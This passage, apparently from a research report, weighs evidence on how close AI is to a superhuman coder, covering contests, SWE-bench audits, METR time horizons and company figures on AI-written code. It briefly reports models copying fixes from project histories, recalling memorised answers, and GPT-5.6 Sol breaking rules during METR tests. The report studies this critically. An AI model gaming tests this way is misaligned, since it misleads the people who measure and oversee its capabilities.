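| AtCoder 2025, heuristic | No figure | At most one submission every five minutes | None during the ten hours, according to The Decoder | The submitted programs |
| ICPC 2025 | No figure | Nine on the hardest problem | No detailed account | The submitted programs |
| AtCoder 2026, heuristic | No figure | At most one submission every five minutes | No detailed account | The submitted programs |
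| AtCoder 2026, algorithm | "Small harness" for using more compute, no figure | Several failures on D and E | No detailed account | The submitted programs |

The harness is software that runs the model repeatedly and manages its attempts. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described it during the livestream of the algorithm contest. He also said the system had no internet access and that its model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release.

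Secret human help is an unlikely explanation for the 2026 result, because a helper would have had to solve two problems that no finalist solved. The lack of compute figures is a bigger weakness in the evidence. The limits on submissions don't make up for it, since a system can write and test thousands of programs privately before it submits one. Each wrong answer in the algorithm division adds a five-minute penalty, but the penalty only separates contestants with equal points, so OpenAI's wrong answers on problem D didn't affect its place.

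OpenAI also sponsored the AtCoder finals in both years, which is a reason to want full disclosure of the conditions. However, a sponsor has little room to influence the scores, because software calculates them from hidden tests.

### Contests since July 2026

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the August 2026 IOI. The best human contestant scored 498.27, a figure that Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) also gives. The developers say they ran the system during the contest, under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the human contestants. This makes the result stronger evidence than a rating calculated months later, but it still depends on the developers' account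 of the conditions.

AtCoder has since restricted AI in its ordinary contests. Its *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) bans contestants from using generative AI in short heuristic contests from 29 August, except for translation and some code completion. AtCoder's reasons were that AI could now do much of the work at a high level from the problem statement alone, and that contestants could buy an advantage by paying for better models and more attempts. The concern about spending applies equally to a company's entry, where the amount spent is usually secret.

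The 2026 ICPC World Finals are due to take place in Dubai from 15 to 20 November.

### Why a contest winner may not be a superhuman coder

A superhuman coder (SC) has to do all the coding in AI research, and contests test only a small part of that work. Contestants get an exact specification of what the program must do and start with an empty file. Dębiak described the problems in AtCoder's algorithm finals as very heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement. By contrast, much of a research engineer's work is fitting a fairly simple idea into hundreds of thousands of lines of existing code.

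Automatic scoring also helps an AI more than it may seem. At the 2024 IOI, OpenAI's system generated thousands of candidate programs and could submit 50 per problem. Choosing the 50 at random would have scored 156 points on average, and the system's own method of choosing scored 213. When OpenAI later raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. The system had written much better programs than the 50 it picked. A company's codebase often has no automatic judge, so somebody has to check whether the code works. Newer models depend less on this help. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, and it scored 396 with 50 submissions and a much simpler method of choosing.

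The heuristic division is closer to practical work, because contestants improve a program over many hours and can't know how good the best possible answer is. Some research engineering is similar, such as reducing the compute a training run uses. But unlike contestants, who are given a score to improve, engineers often have to decide what to measure.

Contests are also weak evidence of whether an AI is as fast as an SC, which works 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. At that speed, a seven-hour contest would take 14 minutes. Dębiak's guess gives a very rough estimate of the AI's speed in the heuristic final. If people needed three more days beyond the original two, the AI did five days' work in two and was 2.5 times as fast. The true ratio could be much higher, because he said "at least" and the AI may have reached its winning score early.

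Cost is even harder to judge. Sakana AI's win cost about $325 an hour. At that rate, a company with 500 research engineers would spend nearly $5 million an hour on the 15,000 agents it would need for a superhuman coder (SC). OpenAI wouldn't pay retail prices for its own models, and prices may have fallen since 2025. But a developer that wins a contest with one expensive system may be able to afford only a few of them.

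### Do contest results predict practical coding ability?

Contests are arguably useful as an early sign, even if they don't test the whole job. OpenAI's models have tended to improve at contest problems and practical software work together. Between o1 and o3, the simulated Codeforces rating rose by 1,051 points, and the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from real projects, rose by 22.8 percentage points. Between o1-preview and o1, the rating rose by 415 points, but the score on a set of 65 larger programming projects rose by only about 3 points.

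These comparisons show contest and practical ability rising at the same time, but they don't quite show that contests give advance notice. The timing of later events is better evidence for that. OpenAI's unreleased model came second at AtCoder in July 2025, and five months later Sakana AI won a smaller contest with models that anyone could pay to use. Practical gains came in the same period, such as the jump Meta reported from coding agents in the last quarter of 2025. Better general models probably explain both developments, but a few months of matching dates can't establish that.

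The prediction should work best when the contest model is a general one. OpenAI says that it did not train its ICPC models for the contest, whereas heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* described the company's 2025 AtCoder entry as specially adapted. Ginsburg shows how much special preparation can raise a score. On the 2025 IOI problems, a small Nemotron model scored 130 points before training on contest problems and 291 after. When it could also generate, test and refine many solutions, it scored 468, enough for gold. There is little reason to expect such preparation to produce a similar gain on an AI company's codebase.

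## Coding benchmarks and task-length measurements

Repository benchmarks test the ability to change existing code, which coding contests do not test. A repository contains a software project's files and the history of changes to them.

### How a repository benchmark works

The best-known repository benchmark, SWE-bench, appeared in 2023 and takes its problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem begins with an issue, a report in which somebody describes a bug or asks for a feature, and which the project's own developers have since resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code. Software then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen:

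- Tests that fail on the old code and pass once somebody has fixed the issue correctly.
- Tests that pass both before and after the fix, to catch patches that break something else.

The model solves the problem only if the patch passes every test.

Some of the original tests rejected correct patches, and some issues were too vague to solve. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. For more than a year, AI developers routinely reported scores on it when they released a model.

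### What OpenAI's audits found

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than half a year earlier. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

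The most common fault was a test that required details the task hadn't specified. In one problem, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for extra features. One original fix dealt with three bugs, and the tests cover all three, although the benchmark's description includes only one.

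About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If they were all impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best models would have had almost no room left to improve. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks, had been confident that only 5 to 10% of the problems were flawed. The true share could be higher than 16%, because the audit left out the 362 problems that o3 usually solved.

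Faulty tests lower a model's score, but the audit also found that exposure to the answers during training raises it. The 12 projects are public, so their code and its history end up in training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the issue for at least some problems. This proves that the models had been trained on some of the answers, but it doesn't measure how much that raised their scores.

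OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew that recommendation within five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review assisted by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

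A model that failed every broken task could score at most about 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of them. This is possible partly because some tests are too lenient. The human reviewers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, where an incomplete patch can pass. A model can also look up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

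### Repeating a developer's test

Outsiders can rerun these benchmarks on any model they can use. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, did so for SWE-bench Pro. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that CAIS used OpenAI's own agent software and reproduced the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported the score honestly, but little evidence that the score measures coding ability, because CAIS used the same faulty tests and public code.

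Changing the test conditions can show how much a score depends on looking up existing fixes. Cursor, which sells a programming tool and a model that competes with Anthropic's, examined how Claude Opus 4.8 reached its answers on SWE-bench Pro. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor that summarised the work, reports that Anthropic's model retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked access to both, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor may benefit from a lower score for Anthropic, but its own model's score fell by about as much.

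The fall is smaller than one might expect from the 63%. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the 87.1 points, but the model lost only 14 of those 55 when it could no longer look things up. The original score was therefore inflated, but the model could solve most of those tasks without help.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Tests show what a patch does, but a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by AI and 47 written by people, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers weren't told whether a patch was written by AI or a person.

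The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some disagreement between reviewers is normal. METR allowed for this by treating 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the bug despite passing.

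METR cautioned that this was not necessarily a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor normally revises a patch after a first review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better. Acceptance by maintainers appeared to be improving more slowly than test scores, but METR considered this evidence weak, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were state of the art on release.

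Task size is a bigger limitation for anyone interested in a superhuman coder (SC). The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with the more than 20,000 that Lifland and Jurkovic expected of an SC.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, whereas a benchmark score of 80% doesn't show how hard the problems were. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current version, which uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

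1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable times, it relies on estimates by experts or on times from its own checks of the task.
2. The AI agent attempts each task six times. METR's staff check the runs for cheating and rescore them if necessary.
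3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for each length of task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

If H is the 50% horizon and k is a number that sets how steeply the curve falls, the chance of success on a task of length t is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

METR first estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes for a 50% success rate and 27 minutes for 80%. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) discusses the first figure as "4 hours and 50 minutes". Putting t = 27 and a success rate of 80% into the formula gives k ≈ 0.58. For an eight-hour task (t = 480), (480 / 289)^0.58 is about 1.35, so the chance of success is 1 / 2.35, or roughly 43%.

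The curve is very shallow. The same numbers imply that the model would have a 23% chance of completing a 40-hour task, but would reach 90% only on tasks of about seven minutes. A model with a long 50% horizon can therefore still fail often on short tasks.

These percentages are averages over many tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the last group.

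The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent spends on them. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. That is well short of the 30-fold advantage a superhuman coder needs, especially as most of METR's contractors are presumably slower than a company's best engineer.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR (2026) released a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. It also moved its tests to different software and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. These changes alone raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes.

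| Model | Released | 50% horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values are from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made the values for recent models up to 20% too high.

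The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. In METR's January figures, it was 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new suite, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because developers had recently spent much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and couldn't keep raising its share of their compute so quickly. The AI Futures Project and others extrapolate these trends to estimate when a superhuman coder might arrive.

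Even experts who followed the trend closely underestimated it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, though, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

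### Why the measure reached its ceiling

In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do most of the tasks. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The shallow curve explains much of the difficulty. Suppose that all 31 of the long tasks took eight hours, and that a new model's curve was as steep as that of Opus 4.5. The model's horizon would be about 16 hours if it succeeded on 60% of those tasks, and about 34 hours if it succeeded on 70%. That difference is only three tasks, so a few broken tasks or lucky attempts could double the result.

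The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain. Paying several experts to spend days on the same task is expensive, and Cotra notes that the times for long tasks are more often guessed. If the guessed times for a group of tasks are twice the true times, the model's horizon will be too long even if every run is scored perfectly.

Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model broke the rules. METR did not regard the figures as robust. Scoring the rule-breaking runs as failures lowers the estimate, even though the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. The estimate rises if they count as successes, but then it partly reflects the model's ability to get around the test, which the test isn't meant to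 measure.

### The tasks METR added in November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR tested public models after adding much longer tasks and open-ended ones that software can't mark.

Progress continued on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown that the forum post predicted hadn't shown up yet. These figures call for some caution because they are second-hand and METR had changed the suite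 again.

The models did much worse where the work needed judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither result rules out a superhuman coder, since people would still choose the experiments. The first counts more against the idea that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is close, because designing useful tests is part of the research a SAR would have to take over.

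### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified so that people and AI agents can attempt them on equal terms. The human times therefore come from people new to the problem, whom METR compares to new hires or freelance contractors. An engineer who already knew the code would often need much less time. Real work also tends to have vaguer goals and involve other people. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests.

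The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work. He used figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI to calculate that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths estimated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

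Part of this gap comes from basing task lengths on people who work at different speeds. Naam says that an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR times. If the researchers at OpenAI and Google were that much faster, a gap of only three or four times would remain. The benchmark horizons in his comparison are also estimates that he inferred from a general capabilities index, not METR measurements. And because the curves are so shallow, the 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If vague instructions or broken tools spoil a fifth of even the shortest tasks, no task is short enough to reach 80%. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for such failures, but the size of the adjustment is a matter of judgment.

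Still, the gap is probably real. In October 2026, OpenAI put its agents' success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours at 35%. Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost a year older, had an estimated 43 to 53% chance of succeeding at tasks of that length in METR's original suite. The definition of an SC concerns an AI company's actual projects, so the lower figure is more relevant, even though it comes from OpenAI's assessment of its own agents.

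### The expenditure horizon

An SC must also be cheap enough to run in huge numbers, and a time horizon doesn't measure cost. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure that includes cost, called the expenditure horizon. For problems where people and agents try to improve a score, it is the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. The agent gives better value than people below that budget and worse value above it. In a companion note, METR (2026) argues that money is a more natural unit than time when both sides have costs.

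METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Participants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. METR concluded that making training 1% faster took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

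METR then gave each of six models a budget of up to $10,000 and five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains turned out to be noise when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 found improvements worth about 1%, for an expenditure horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 found about 1.5%, for a horizon of $3,300. People would have achieved about 4% with the full $10,000.

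These amounts depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. The horizon of Opus 4.8 would fall to $120 if people could make a 1% improvement for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. The agents' setup was also wasteful, since most of the money went on running experiments, though METR thought a cheaper setup would not change the horizons dramatically. The project's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted only about 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5.

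With an SC, the two cost curves might never cross, because the agent would be better value than people at any budget. METR notes that the expenditure horizon would then not be well defined, and that if this were true of all frontier research, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were far from that on NanoGPT. But the speedrun doesn't test only coding. One contributor told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, so even an SC might do badly on it if it relied on people for ideas.

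Costs look much better on tasks that agents can already do. Cunningham (2026), an economist at METR, argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents can mostly either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. Redwood Research estimated that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have become longer. The philosopher Toby Ord had raised the possibility that costs grow faster than horizons, which would make AI systems less competitive with people over time and mean that part of the trend in horizons only reflects higher spending. Redwood Research's estimate suggests that this hasn't happened so far.

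Even at 3% of the human cost, an SC may be too expensive. In the earlier example of a company with 500 research engineers, the SC does the work of 450,000. At METR's $150 an hour, or about $300,000 a year, that many engineers would cost $135 billion a year, and 3% of that is about $4 billion. The SC is allowed only 5% of the company's compute, so the company would need a compute budget of about $81 billion a year. This calculation is very rough, because the 3% applies to tasks that models already complete about half the time, and an SC would have to manage harder ones as well. It suggests that the cost condition is demanding but not absurd for a company with a very large compute budget.

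### Released and internal models

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can repeat the developer's tests, block shortcuts that let a model pass without solving the task, and ask experts to review the results. They can establish with reasonable confidence that one model is better than another at well-specified programming tasks, and roughly how fast models are improving at them. They have less evidence about work that software can't grade, and no benchmark in use comes close to covering all the coding in AI research.

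The audits of SWE-bench show that a developer's published score for an internal model establishes little by itself. A reader would also need to know whether the model had seen the answers in training or could look them up during the test. The GPT-5.6 Sol result shows that a developer could also choose among three very different horizons from the same data.

METR tests some models before release, if a developer gives it access, but it publishes a time horizon only once the model is public. It added the early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, more than ten weeks after Anthropic began using the model internally. METR also skips some models, and in May it had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that one estimate of the speedup in Anthropic's progress rose from 1.7 times to 1.9 times when data on unreleased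 models were included.

Without such access, an outsider can only extend the public trend. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 1.2-month lead that Lifland and Jurkovic estimated would make the internal model's horizon about a quarter longer than the best public model's. A six-month lead, the top of their range, would make it about three times as long. These estimates will be too low if the internal model is a bigger improvement than usual, as Mythos Preview was.

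## Company figures on how much code and research work AI does

AI companies can observe how much of their programming their models do and how often the models fail at it, which outsiders can't test. Several companies now publish figures on this. The figures cover real work on the companies' own codebases, some of it by unreleased models, which makes them more relevant than benchmark scores to forecasts of a superhuman coder (SC). However, each company decides what to count, does the counting and chooses which results to publish.

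### Shares of AI-written code

Google's chief executive said in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and Google has since reported 50% and then 75%. When AI's share triples from 25% to 75%, the amount of AI code per human-written line rises ninefold, from a third of a line to three lines. A high share doesn't require very capable AI, because a programmer who keeps accepting a tool's suggestions for the rest of a line can raise AI's share as much as one who hands whole tasks to an agent.

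Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025. Redwood Research estimated that it was about 50% in October 2025. If that estimate is right, Claude wrote about as much of the merged code as people did in October, and more than four times as much as they did seven months later.

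Some reports cite a public estimate by Anthropic's leaders that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, including scripts and experimental code. The figure of over 80% covers only lines merged to production, and Anthropic got it by tracing which lines came from Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* uses the higher number in its headline and explains both in the text. An Economist article carried by Mint describes the lower figure as a share of the code Anthropic "published", but merged code goes into the company's own codebase and may never be made public.

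Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative. The tracing misses some of Claude's lines, and the remaining 20% includes code that other software generated automatically, so people wrote less than 20% of the merged lines by hand. The count doesn't cover who decided what to build, how long people spent checking the result, or how much of Claude's code was never merged.

### From a share to an amount

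Like the 90% share in the earlier example of a team of programmers, a share of 80% fits both a large rise in output and no rise at all. Let s be the share that AI writes, and let h be the amount of code people write themselves, as a multiple of what they wrote before they had AI. Total output, as a multiple of its old level, is then

output = h / (1 − s)

If people write as much code as before (h = 1), an AI share of 0.8 means total output is 1 / 0.2, or five times the old output. If they write only a fifth as much (h = 0.2), the same share gives 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, so output hasn't changed.

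Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The piece's introduction gives the baseline as 2021–2025, but its detailed account says that output stayed constant through 2024 and began to rise in 2025. With an output of 8 and a share of exactly 0.8, h is 1.6, which would mean that each engineer was merging 60% more code from sources other than Claude than before.

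People are unlikely to be writing 60% more code by hand at a company where one employee reported writing none for about five months. The missed lines and the automatically generated code probably explain much of the difference. If people write no more by hand than they did in 2024, the eightfold increase in merged lines means they wrote at most an eighth (12.5%) of them. The leaders' estimate of 90% may therefore be close to the truth even for merged code.

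Anthropic warned that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity over quality. The company also said it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the code. But some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were presumably useful, but if Anthropic would never have assigned an engineer to the job for four years, they were worth less to the company than that much of an engineer's time.

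OpenAI has reported a similar trend in less detail. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, the amount of code per active contributor has risen several-fold since before 2025. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though OpenAI noted that its compute had also grown a lot. Code volume alone can't show how much AI speeds up the researchers.

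### Does the code work?

Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code succeeds at its staff's tasks. A session counts as a success if it clearly completed the user's tasks without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimated the same work would take a person two to three days.

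A Claude model judged the sessions. It may too readily accept another Claude model's report that everything works, and some bugs appear only weeks later. Anthropic also cautions that changes in the workload can shift the success rates in the short term. These problems probably don't explain all of a rise as large as 50 percentage points, but the 76% figure is much less certain than the fact that the rate increased.

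The evidence on code quality is weaker because it rests on the opinions of Anthropic's staff. Many thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026, but others disagreed. Anthropic did test Claude's ability to review code. It ran an automated review of past changes to its codebase and found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That figure doesn't show how often Claude raised false alarms, which also affects how useful a reviewer is.

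### Anthropic's tests of research work

A superhuman coder (SC) would do the coding for research, so it matters how well Claude carries out an experiment once somebody has set the goal. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

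Anthropic calls this kind of optimisation superhuman, which seems justified for this test. As Anthropic acknowledges, the 52-fold speedup means little outside the test, because a speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The test also has a fixed goal and an exact score, which favours AI, as contests do.

To test research judgment, Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave various models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

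Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had done badly, so this result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than they do. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If all research consisted of these two types of moment, the researcher would have to be going wrong in over two thirds of them for Mythos Preview to be better more than half the time. Its improvement on Opus 4.5 is more informative, because both models were tested on the same 129 moments.

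In Anthropic's most ambitious example, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers can measure progress as the share of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one that a method closes. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. At $150 an hour, the rate METR used for its cost estimates, the two people's week would have cost about $12,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The resulting method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

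### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It is broader than a share of code, since research also involves planning and analysis. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the bottom and the top of the scale:

- *AL0:* AI plays no part in the work.
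- *AL3, "collaborates":* AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- *AL4, "leads":* AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- *AL5:* AI works autonomously, from identifying a problem to deploying the solution.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. That total includes the 26% Claude led, so Claude collaborated on roughly another 65%. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "also collaborates" on about 90% of the work, which a reader could easily mistake for a separate share. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

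Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, based on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI-produced work and the lack of a standard method. If the models overrate Claude's contribution, the 26% figure is too high. But the same bias would have inflated February's figure too, so it can't easily explain a rise from almost nothing. A change in what staff write down would be a more serious problem for the trend, because if they mentioned Claude more often in their messages by August, the models could have seen more of its work without Claude doing more.

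The result also depends on how the index weights different tasks. For example, a project might have 30 small tasks that take an engineer an hour each and one design problem that takes 70 hours. If Claude leads only the small tasks, it leads 97% of the tasks but only 30% of the work measured in engineer hours.

A company with an SC would have nearly all its coding at AL4 or AL5, but a company with nearly all its coding at those levels wouldn't necessarily have an SC, because AL4 has no standard for speed or cost and allows people to finish the parts that Claude can't do. Anthropic did publish one figure related to the SC's scale, reporting that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. A company with 1,000 research engineers would need 30,000 agents for an SC, but those agents would also have to meet the conditions on speed and compute,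 which are harder to meet.

### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI has published the most detailed record of how often agents succeed at its researchers' tasks. In November 2026, it estimated that its agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures are for tasks that the agents completed on their own.

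The success rate varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's examples with two that the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
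| Writing code for the systems that run trained models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The agents were weakest at some of the programming an SC would have to do. An SC has to handle every kind of coding task in AI research, so the 25% at the bottom of the table is more relevant than the average.

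OpenAI said in its announcement that agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. That rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and researchers may not assign tasks they expect an agent to fail, so it doesn't measure the share of all research that agents do. In September, OpenAI reported that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what its agents produced.

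### How OpenAI estimated success and difficulty

The success rates OpenAI published in September came from the AI classifier mentioned earlier. OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed, whereas METR times people on many of its tasks. If OpenAI's estimates were double the true times, its results for four-to-eight-hour tasks would describe tasks that take two to four hours.

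OpenAI omitted points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users from its main chart. It also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could matter a lot. If a quarter of all outcomes were uncertain and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% (if every uncertain case was a failure) to 60% (if every one was a success).

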